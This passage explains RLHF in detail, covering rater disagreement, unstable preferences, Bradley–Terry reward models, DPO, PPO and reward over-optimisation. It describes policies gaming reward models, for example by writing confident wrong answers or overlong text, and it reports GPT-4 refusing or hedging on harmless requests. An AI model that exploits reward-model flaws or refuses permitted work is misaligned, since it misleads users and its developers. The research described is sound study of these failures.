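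Raters also described judging subjects they did not know. One super rater who had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics said he had no knowledge of either. According to a TechCrunch report cited by the Guardian, Google told contractors in December 2024 to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. OpenAI had generally told InstructGPT's trainers to skip such prompts.

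When two of Google's raters disagreed, they met to settle the difference. One worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli, whom the Guardian interviewed, said such meetings can improve accuracy, but that people with more motivation or cultural standing may sway the result. A high agreement rate after such meetings is therefore weak evidence that the answers are right.

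These accounts also come from only ten workers out of thousands, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. Google told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, inaccurate ratings would mislead Google about Gemini's quality without training Gemini to be worse.

Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out the labellers with lower agreement rates, but this did not improve their reward model. Comparisons that labellers had marked with low confidence were less useful than the others but still worth keeping. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, so the benefit of more data outweighed the extra noise in that project.

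### Disagreements about values

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of a particular group of paid, mostly English-speaking contractors, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. They did not claim to have trained it on human values in general.

OpenAI's researchers tested whether those preferences were peculiar to the individual trainers. They divided the trainers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' choices, and used the models to predict the fifth group's. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for trainers whose choices were in the training data. The models had therefore learned preferences that the groups largely shared. But all five groups came from the same screened team, so the test is poor evidence about users unlike them.

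A developer usually can't see that a question divides people when only one trainer judges each comparison. If several trainers judge it, taking the majority vote still hides the division, because a three-to-two split is recorded as a single winner. Ouyang and colleagues recognised that the average preference may be the wrong target. They suggested that when a text mainly affects a minority group, a developer might give more weight to trainers from that group.

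Some apparent conflicts over values are disagreements about what a word means. One trainer may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so showing a trainer the same pair of responses twice will not reveal the problem. Clearer instructions might remove this kind of disagreement, but trainers who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion will still disagree after reading them.

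### Preferences that form when someone asks

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) drew on sixty years of survey research to argue that developers have worked hard on combining trainers' preferences without first checking that the preferences exist. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were close to random. In later experiments, people chose one option in a direct comparison but gave the other a higher score, and they reacted differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate".

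Ghafouri and colleagues took from this work a distinction between non-attitudes, where a person has no opinion but answers anyway, and constructed preferences, which a person puts together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They think a non-attitude contains no information about values and that a developer should discard it or give it less weight. A constructed preference contains some, but the choice might change with the wording.

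They tested the idea on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and some scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of these exchanges, or about 20%, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions when a chatbot replied to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help.

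The other dataset, PluriHarms, has ratings of how harmful a user's request is. It includes three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

These results show that many individual scores are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of 44 inconsistencies in PRISM (57%) as non-attitudes, but they had selected all 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the percentage does not apply to trainers' judgements in general. They also sorted the cases largely by subject. A conflict over a routine greeting counted as a non-attitude because they saw no plausible basis for a preference, while a conflict over whether Kanye West is a good role model counted as a constructed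 preference. Their finding that non-attitudes cluster in generic content therefore follows partly from how they defined the term.

They also found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms's raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that inconsistency biases judgements towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that, on this scale, somebody who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

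The biggest gap between this evidence and RLHF is that both datasets contain scores rather than comparisons. A person who gives a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to an insult every time, and developers adopted comparisons partly because people use scales inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task than scoring, and that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences. Their argument is strongest for close choices about tone, politics or harm, where a trainer has two defensible answers and no settled view.

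They argue that inattention alone does not explain why raters were inconsistent, since the inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks, and personal characteristics explained almost none of it. If they are right, better screening would not solve the problem. They leave open whether filtering out the unstable judgements would produce a better reward model.

### Estimating each trainer's reliability

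Another way to handle inconsistent labels is to keep them and estimate how reliable each person is. Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has a true preference, which nobody observes directly. Each person votes for the first answer, the second or a tie. The method estimates the true preferences from the votes, checks how often each person matches those estimates, and then estimates the preferences again with more weight on the people who matched. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change. It also estimates each person's habits, such as a tendency to call a tie whenever a choice is hard.

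Huang and colleagues then drop the comparisons for which a tie is the most likely true preference. Their method classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, up from 12% under ordinary voting. They weight each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable people agree, so a unanimous vote influences training more than a three-to-two split. In their main test, though, a pair that divided reliable people evenly still counted for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

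Huang and colleagues tried the method on two models with seven and eight billion parameters, two datasets and three training methods that learn from pairs directly, without a separate reward model. They scored the results on benchmarks in which a language model picks the better answer. Of 36 scores, 32 rose and four fell slightly. They marked 15 of the increases as statistically significant. In a typical case, a Llama model's win rate on hard prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. A much simpler method, deleting the comparisons people had felt least confident about, raised it to 45.2%, about half as large a gain.

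The second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as if it belonged to one person. This can only approximate each rater's reliability. The scores still improved overall, perhaps because the method also removes and downweights contested pairs.

This method partly answers Ghafouri and colleagues, because it can class a pair as a tie and discard it when people's choices are no better than random. But it needs several people to judge the same comparisons, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one label. It also treats a consistent minority as unreliable. If 70% of trainers prefer warm answers and 30% prefer blunt ones, the second group will keep disagreeing with the estimated true preference and lose influence, even though nobody in it has made a mistake. Huang and colleagues say the true preference is a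 statistical summary and is not meant to "force a single objectively correct answer", but in practice the model still trains on one winner.

Shared errors distort the results of this method, as they do in a simple vote. If four trainers believe that air magnifies the Moon and a fifth correctly disagrees, the method lowers its estimate of the fifth trainer's reliability. A developer can guard against this by mixing in questions whose answers it has already verified and scoring trainers on those. This works for factual questions, such as the distance to the Moon, but not for judgments that have no verified answer, such as whether a reply to a grieving user is warm enough.

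## How rankings become a numerical reward

A ranking puts a few answers in order, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer the language model writes, including answers no trainer has read. For InstructGPT, OpenAI got that number by fitting a statistical model of contests to the trainers' comparisons. OpenAI has not published the formula it used for GPT-4, but its outline of GPT-4's training is consistent with the same method.

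### From a comparison to a probability

Statisticians call the model Bradley–Terry, after the two people who formalised it in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits Zermelo with introducing it in 1929. The model is often used to rank sports players. It gives each competitor a score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their scores.

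In RLHF, the competitors are answers to the same prompt. If answer w has the score r_w and answer l has the score r_l, then

P(a trainer prefers w to l) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any gap into the probability that w wins. A gap of −1 gives 27%, a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

A statistician can estimate a separate score for each tennis player because each one plays many matches. A chat model's answer usually appears in only one ranking, so the reward model has to calculate the answer's score from the text of the prompt and answer. That way, what it learns from one answer carries over to others.

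Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a GPT-3 model with six billion parameters. They replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could sometimes predict the trainers' choices better, but its training was less stable and it needed far more computing power. They used the smaller one to train InstructGPT policies of every size.

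Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten to every score wouldn't change them. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the trainers' own demonstrations averaged zero. This sets the overall level but not the level for each prompt, because trainers never compare answers to different prompts. If an answer about the Moon scores 1.5 and an answer about contract law scores 0.5, the first isn't necessarily better.

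### The loss for one ranking

During training, the developer adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the trainers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r_w − r_l),

where w is now the answer the trainer preferred and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero if the reward model gave the trainer's choice a high probability, and large if it favoured the other answer. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of log 2, or about 0.693, on every comparison.

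Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs from a ranking. A ranking of nine answers has six times as many pairs as a ranking of four, but averaging gives the two rankings equal weight.

Suppose the trainer ranked the four Moon answers in the order A, B, C, D, and a partly trained reward model gives them scores of 1.5, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4. The last column shows what the loss would be if the scores of B and C were swapped.

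| Trainer's choice | Gap | Predicted chance | Loss | Loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 64.6% | 0.437 | 0.241 |
| A over C | 1.3 | 78.6% | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| A over D | 1.9 | 87.0% | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| B over C | 0.7 | 66.8% | 0.403 | 1.103 |
| B over D | 1.3 | 78.6% | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| C over D | 0.6 | 64.6% | 0.437 | 0.241 |
| Mean | | | 0.317 | 0.433 |

The original scores already put A, B, C and D in the right order, but training continues to widen the gaps. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by one minus the predicted chance of that win. The reward model predicted A's win over D more confidently than A's win over B, so the push is 0.13 for the first and 0.35 for the second. Averaged over the six pairs, the push is +0.116 for A, +0.032 for B, −0.032 for C and −0.116 for D.

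After the swap, almost all the extra loss comes from the pair the model ranks in the wrong order. The push on B rises to +0.135 and the push on C falls to −0.135, about four times as strong as before. The answer with a score of 0.9, which was moving slightly up as B, now moves sharply down as C.

These pushes change the four scores by changing the network's parameters, so the same update also changes the scores of similar answers, including answers to other prompts.

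### Why InstructGPT kept each ranking together

Ouyang and colleagues first tried shuffling all the comparisons into one large dataset. After a single pass through it, the reward model had overfitted, meaning it had learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not help it with new ones. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer takes part in eight comparisons. Shuffling spreads these across training, so the same answer can update the reward model up to eight separate times.

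The comparisons are also closely related, since all 36 come from one trainer's reading of one prompt.

The researchers instead put every pair from a prompt into the same update. The reward model scored each answer once, and they used those scores to calculate the gap for each pair. This took much less computing, stopped the overfitting and made the model much better at predicting comparisons it had not trained on. Each update used 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. Going through the full dataset more than once still caused overfitting, so they stopped after one pass.

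### What noisy labels do to the scores

The fitted gap between two answers' rewards depends on how consistently trainers prefer one of them. Suppose 100 trainers compare the same pair, and 75 choose the better answer. Their choices push the gap wider, while the other 25 push it narrower. The pushes balance when the reward model predicts a 75% chance that a trainer will choose the better answer, because 75 pushes of 0.25 equal 25 pushes of 0.75. The gap is then log(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.10.

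| Trainers choosing the better answer | Fitted gap | Lowest possible mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 |
| 84% | 1.66 | 0.440 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.562 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.673 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 |

The 84% row matches the rough estimate of one trainer's accuracy based on InstructGPT's agreement rate. If all 100 trainers chose the same answer, widening the gap would always reduce the loss slightly, so the size of the gap would depend on when training stopped.

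InstructGPT usually had one trainer per comparison, but a reward model is trained on thousands of pairs with similar differences. If trainers notice a certain kind of factual error 60% of the time and guess otherwise, they choose the correct answer 80% of the time (60% plus half of the remaining 40%), and the model learns to give that answer a reward about 1.39 higher. If they notice the error only 20% of the time, they choose the correct answer 60% of the time, and the gap in reward falls to 0.41.

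The weaker the signal about correctness, the more other features decide the score. If trainers choose the more polished of two equally accurate answers 65% of the time, polish adds 0.62 to the score. If correctness adds 1.10, a plain correct answer scores 0.48 higher than a polished wrong one, which gives it a predicted 62% chance of being chosen. If correctness adds only 0.41, the polished wrong answer scores 0.21 higher. This assumes that the two effects are additive, which may not be true of real judgements.

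Xing (2026) models this problem mathematically in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. In the model, the gap that appears in the comparisons has two parts. The first is a default, such as a liking for a familiar format. The second is the real difference in quality multiplied by the attention the trainer gives it. Halving the attention halves the second part but not the default, and it takes four times as many comparisons to tell which answer is better.

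Collecting more comparisons doesn't separate the two parts. With enough data, a developer can learn exactly how often people choose one answer over another, but different combinations of quality, attention and defaults would produce the same choices. Xing therefore distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the answers are close from those where the difference is hidden. Trainers may split evenly on either kind, and the reward model then gives both answers equal scores, even if one contains a serious error that trainers missed.

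### What comparisons cannot convey

If all four Moon answers were false and a trainer still ranked them A, B, C, D, the calculation would be the same. Only comparisons on other prompts could train the reward model to detect the falsehoods.

The ranking doesn't include the trainer's reasons for preferring A to D, so the reward model could learn to reward accuracy, the word "probably" or the mention of a photograph. It can learn which feature matters only if other comparisons contain one feature without the others. If the correct answers in a dataset are usually also the longer ones, the reward model can predict most choices by rewarding length.

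Pooled preferences can also be circular. Suppose 60% of trainers prefer X to Y because it is more accurate, 60% prefer Y to Z because it has more detail, and 60% prefer Z to X because it is shorter. No set of scores can match all three preferences. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, and so predicts a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in every pair. Fang and colleagues explain that the problem arises because there are fewer scores than preferences. Nine answers form 36 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but nine scores have only eight independent differences.

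Even when the majority's preferences don't form a circle, the fitted order can contradict them. Xing shows this with three items; the percentages here are invented for illustration. Suppose Z gives a wrong date and Y gives the right one. Trainers who read the two side by side notice the contradiction, and 80% choose Y. X is the best answer but doesn't mention the date, so trainers comparing it with Z can easily miss Z's error, and only 55% choose X. Between X and Y, 52% choose X.

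The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.88 for Y, 0.59 for X and 0 for Z. Y ranks first because it wins the most comparisons overall. The model predicts that 57% of trainers would choose Y over X, when 52% actually choose X.

Xing also found circular patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The patterns were too large to be sampling noise, so no single score per chatbot can fit the votes exactly. Uneven attention could cause them, but so could differences in people's tastes or a different mix of questions for each pair of chatbots.

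A fitted gap of 1.10 could mean that every trainer mildly prefers the same response, or that three-quarters of them firmly prefer it and the rest prefer the other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that treating a 75% choice rate as a weak preference can be reasonable, but object that the usual statistical models can't distinguish a weak preference from non-attitudes (choices made without a real opinion) or from reactions to wording and order.

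Whole rankings preserve some of this information. Suppose half the trainers rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were guessing, but Y is always in the middle, which guessing would not produce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers cannot identify groups with different preferences from pairs alone and need rankings of at least three answers. OpenAI collected such rankings for InstructGPT, but its loss function adds up a separate term for each pair, which discards the pattern.

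A developer who suspects separate groups can fit what Fang and colleagues describe as a mixture, a model with one set of scores for each group. Such models are hard to fit reliably, and the developer still has to decide which group's scores, or what combination of them, to use to train the policy.

### Whole rankings and ties

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to a complete ranking. It treats the trainer as choosing the best answer from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, an answer's chance of being chosen next is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to the score of each remaining answer, including itself.

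With the original scores for the Moon answers, A has a 50.7% chance of coming first. B then has a 56.5% chance of coming next, and C has a 64.6% chance of beating D. Multiplying these gives an 18.5% chance of the ranking A, B, C, D, compared with 4.2% if all 24 orders were equally likely. The loss is −log 0.185, or about 1.69.

This calculation uses three choices instead of six overlapping comparisons, so it doesn't count each pair as a separate judgment by the trainer. With only two answers, Plackett–Luce gives the same result as Bradley–Terry.

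Plackett–Luce also assumes that adding another answer never changes the relative odds of the existing ones. This can be unrealistic when two answers are nearly identical. B has a 27.8% chance of coming first among the four Moon answers. If the chat model produced a second, almost identical copy of A, the formula would lower B's chance to 18.5%. But trainers who liked A would probably divide their votes between the two copies, leaving B's chance about the same. Answers sampled from one chat model can easily be this similar.

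Neither model assigns a probability to ties. InstructGPT's trainers could record ties, but its reward model never used them. Fang and colleagues list two statistical extensions from the 1960s and 1970s that include ties, Rao–Kupper and Davidson. In both, a tie is most likely when the two scores are equal, so fitting the model to a recorded tie moves the scores closer together.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how reward models score equally good answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so there are seven correct answers. A reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the differences among the seven. Otherwise, reinforcement learning could reward the chat model more for switching from "green" to "red" than for correcting a mistake.

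### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains a chat model on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. It is an alternative to the method OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

DPO starts from the trade-off in reinforcement learning between a high reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as the KL penalty. Let π_ref(y|x) be the starting model's probability of writing answer y to prompt x, and let β set the strength of the penalty. The policy that makes the best trade-off writes y with a probability proportional to

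π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

One can rearrange this to find the reward that would make a given policy π the best one:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

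−log σ(β log[π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)]).

An answer's score now measures how much more likely the chat model has become to write it. Training makes the preferred answer, w, more likely relative to the other one, l. If β is 0.1 and the scores must differ by 1.10 to match the comparisons, the odds of writing w rather than l must rise by a factor of about 59,000. Small changes to each token's probability can produce this increase, because the probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities. If both answers have 200 tokens, it is enough to raise each token's probability by less than 3% in w and lower it by a similar amount in l.

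DPO simplifies training but keeps the problem Xing raises with Bradley–Terry, because it still treats choices as measurements of a difference in reward. With no separate reward model, a hidden error or a circular preference affects the chat model directly. Like Bradley–Terry, DPO needs an extension to handle ties, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) supplies.

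In practice, basic DPO and training with a separate reward model differ mainly in which answers the chat model learns from. Basic DPO uses the answers already in the comparison dataset, while a reward model can score new answers as the chat model changes. Malik and colleagues compared the two methods using Tulu 3, an openly available chat model with eight billion parameters. It averaged 54.1 on their tests before this stage, and DPO raised that to 60.3. Their best PPO model scored higher than the DPO model, but they had tried many settings and reported the best checkpoint from each run, so the result doesn't show that PPO is generally better.

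### How accurately reward models predict people's choices

At 72.4%, InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the trainers in their data about as well as another trainer's choices would have.

Disagreement also limits how high this figure can go. If each trainer is right 84% of the time, a perfect reward model would match a trainer's choices only 84% of the time, and the mismatches would be the trainer's mistakes. A reward model that learned the trainers' shared errors could therefore score higher than one that avoided them.

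More recent results are mixed. *DualEval* (2026) tested how well two reward models predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred, excluding ties. The proprietary model, owned by the researchers' own organisation, predicted the winner for 87.5% of mathematics pairs, 73.9% of coding pairs, 74.2% of general pairs and 71.5% of miscellaneous pairs. A public reward model did worse in every category, at 57.3% for coding and 70.8% for mathematics. Across all 891 pairs, the proprietary model averaged about 75% and the public one about 62%.

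The proprietary model's average is only slightly above InstructGPT's 72.4%, but the prompts, answers and judges were all different, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward models have improved. Preferences between two strong answers may be harder to predict than preferences in the pairs OpenAI used in 2022. The mathematics figure comes from only 120 pairs, so it could easily be off by six points.

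Malik and colleagues avoid the problem of human disagreement by mostly testing whether a reward model can pick an answer they have verified. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real users. In most parts, the reward model scores one acceptable answer and three worse ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They checked the answers with a combination of language models, automatic tests and manual review.

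The best model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1 across the benchmark's six parts. It scored 98.4 at recognising answers that stayed on topic and 96.7 on safety, but 84.6 on factual accuracy, 77.6 on mathematics and 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. These scores measure something different from InstructGPT's 72.4%, since a reward model could do well on the benchmark and still be poor at predicting which of two correct answers a person would prefer.

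*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well reward models handle people's differing tastes. Zhou and Li wrote four answers in different styles for each task and adapted the prompts to express different users' preferences. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer only 49.27% of the time. A reward model that has learned what the average trainer likes may be little help when a particular user wants something else.

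High accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee a better chat model either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original *RewardBench* (2024) tended to produce worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues' newer benchmark did better at predicting how well reward models pick the best of several answers. When 113 reward models each chose from 16 answers, their benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of their picks (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

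The correlation was much weaker when the researchers used 17 reward models to train a chat model with PPO. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring ones gave little or no improvement because their developers had built them from a different model than the one being trained.

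## What happens when a model is trained on that reward

A reward model that predicts most human choices can still be a poor guide for training. Reinforcement learning makes the chat model more likely to give answers that score well, including some that score well only because the reward model misjudges them.

### The objective

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average, over customers' prompts (x) and the policy's own answers (y):

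r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, in which π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the penalty's strength. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes more different.

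Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write Moon answer A, which the reward model scored at 1.5. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so if β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.115 and A's score drops only slightly, to 1.385. That value of β comes from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), an open study of the two training methods. Its researchers tried values between 0.01 and 0.05 and settled on 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

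Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, which means raising the reward model's score so far that real quality stops improving or falls. The reward model learned mostly from answers like the starting model's, so there is less reason to trust its scores as the policy's answers move further from those.

InstructGPT's objective had a third term, which rewarded the policy for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. Reinforcement learning had lowered the model's results on some public language benchmarks, and OpenAI added this term to reverse the drop. The term had little effect on which answers people preferred. OpenAI has not said whether it used a similar term for GPT-4.

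### One update with PPO

An update starts with the policy answering a batch of prompts. The reward model then gives each finished answer one score. In InstructGPT's training, the exchange ended with that answer, so the score could not reflect how a user might have replied.

Training compares each answer's score with a predicted score. A second network, the value function, makes the prediction from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. Ouyang and colleagues started this network as a copy of the reward model. If it predicts 0.55 for the Moon question, the update makes the tokens of answer A more likely, because its score of 1.5 is 0.95 higher than expected, and those of answer D less likely, because its score of −0.4 is 0.95 lower. Comparing each answer with a prediction for the same prompt also keeps the policy from gaining just because a prompt tends to produce high scores.

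One batch is a small, noisy sample, so a big change based on it would be risky. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) divides each token's new probability by its probability when the policy generated the answer. Once this ratio has moved from 1 by more than a set limit, commonly 20%, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. The policy then generates new answers and the cycle repeats.

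PPO limits how much the policy can change in each step, but many small steps could still take it far from the starting model. The KL penalty discourages this because it grows with the total distance from that model.

The single score also doesn't show which part of the answer raised it. When A scores well, the update can make every token in A more likely, including those in "probably" and the mention of a photograph. Over thousands of answers, the features that regularly accompany high scores become more common, including any that the reward model scores highly even though they have nothing to do with quality.

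### How over-optimisation develops

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To observe this in RLHF, researchers would need people to judge the policy's answers repeatedly during training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Their "gold" judge was InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used nine-tenths of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised a chat model's answers against one of the smaller models and used the gold judge to check whether the answers were really getting better. They made the gold judge larger than the models trained on its labels because, as *Reward Model Ensembles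 Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully.

As training went on, the small reward model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues found this pattern with PPO and with a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the chat model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score R, which starts at zero, roughly followed these curves:

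- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The numbers a and b come from fitting the curves to the results. Roughly, a is how much quality each step gains early on, and b is how quickly the gains shrink. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero when d is twice as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is about 2.7 times as large. Once either curve falls below zero, the answers are worse than those of the untrained policy, even though the reward model scores them far higher.

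Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then ran the experiment with n as high as 60,000 and found that the curve's prediction held. The reinforcement learning curve is known to be wrong at the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, a hardly changed as the reward model grew, but b fell steadily. With a at 1, for example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79 and move the peak further from the starting model.

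More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. A developer with too few human judgements therefore can't make up the shortfall by reusing them.

A chat model with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so they may have missed a trend.

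More surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only stopped the policy from going as far, much as ending training early would have done. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on their settings, and they could not explain why PPO's own limit on each step seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. If the result holds more widely, the penalty lets a developer choose a point on the curve but does not improve the curve. A developer with no gold judge must also find the peak another way, such as by asking people to compare answers from several stages of training.

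### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the answer's real quality plus noise, and the two vary equally. Selecting for high scores then favors quality and luck equally, so an extra point of reward brings only half a point of quality on average. Under simple assumptions about the noise, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

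Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, and at some length, longer answers stop being better.

New comparisons can correct this, because trainers see the overlong answers and rank them lower. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, how much it might help to divide training into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. For the same total distance, their formula adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and the number of rounds can't grow without limit. Dividing the training also doesn't reduce the losses from random noise.

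The gold judge made these experiments possible, but it always ranks the same pair the same way, while InstructGPT's trainers disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons. The gold judge and the smaller reward models were also all built on GPT-3, so they may share weaknesses that people don't have.

The most serious limit is that the gold judge was trained on people's choices. If trainers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the gold judge can learn to score it higher too. A policy that writes confident wrong answers more often would then appear to improve on both scores. Gao and colleagues say this mismatch between people's labels and what people really want is the main thing their experiments leave out. Their curves show how far a reward model can drift from the gold judge, but they don't measure how good that judge is.

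### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI did not publish a curve of this kind for GPT-4, but it compared the pretrained model with the finished one on the multiple-choice parts of its exams. It reported averages of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

Individual scores changed more than the average did. Of 28 exams and exam sections, scores rose on 13 and fell on 15. The score on Advanced Placement (AP) Chemistry, an exam used in American schools, rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while the AP Microeconomics score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Many of the tests are short. The microeconomics test had 30 questions, so the drop amounts to four answers. The score on the longest test, a medical self-assessment with 1,080 questions, fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, but the average gives that test no more weight than the microeconomics test.

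These results are good evidence that RLHF taught GPT-4 few new facts and erased few old ones. But multiple-choice answers don't show tone, structure or tact, so the results are poor evidence about the qualities that trainers judge. OpenAI did not compare the two models on written answers because its method of collecting them probably favoured a model that had learned to follow instructions.

OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss of calibration on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so the test compared the probability the model gave each option with how often options given that probability were right.

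The 70.2% preference for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of the effect of RLHF, since both models were trained with it. OpenAI did not report how often people preferred GPT-4 with RLHF to GPT-4 without it, so the clearest evidence from human raters for the value of this training still comes from InstructGPT.

OpenAI also described faults that remained after RLHF. GPT-4 could still give criminal advice when asked, and it could refuse harmless requests or hedge too much in answering them. An early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI said that such behaviour can arise when the instructions to trainers leave something unspecified, which may explain the cigarette refusal. OpenAI responded partly by adding rewards based on written rules.

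### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A trained policy usually doesn't reproduce the proportions in its trainers' choices. Suppose two versions of an answer are equally good, one confident and one cautious, and 55% of trainers prefer the confident one. The reward model learns a small reward gap between them, about 0.20. If the starting model writes each version half the time, the trained policy will write the confident one 55% of the time only if β is 1.

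The policy that best trades off reward against the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the confident version by e^(gap/β). With a β of 0.05, the multiplier is about 55.

| Trainers who prefer the confident version | Best policy's share of confident answers, β = 0.2 | Best policy's share of confident answers, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 60% | 83% |
| 55% | 73% | 98% |
| 60% | 88% | more than 99.9% |

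Developers usually stop training before the policy reaches this theoretical best, so real shifts should be smaller. The table still shows why a small bias in a trainer's choices can become a large one in the model. A fully trained policy will almost never give the cautious answer, even though a trainer who slightly favours confidence will often choose it.

The same arithmetic applies to good qualities. If 75% of trainers prefer the correct answer, the best policy will nearly always write it when it can. A preference for confidence is then harmless, because a confident, correct answer gets the highest reward. The preference is harmful when the model doesn't know the right answer or trainers can't recognise it, because the policy can then still increase its reward by sounding sure, even though it has nothing to gain from correctness.

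### Length

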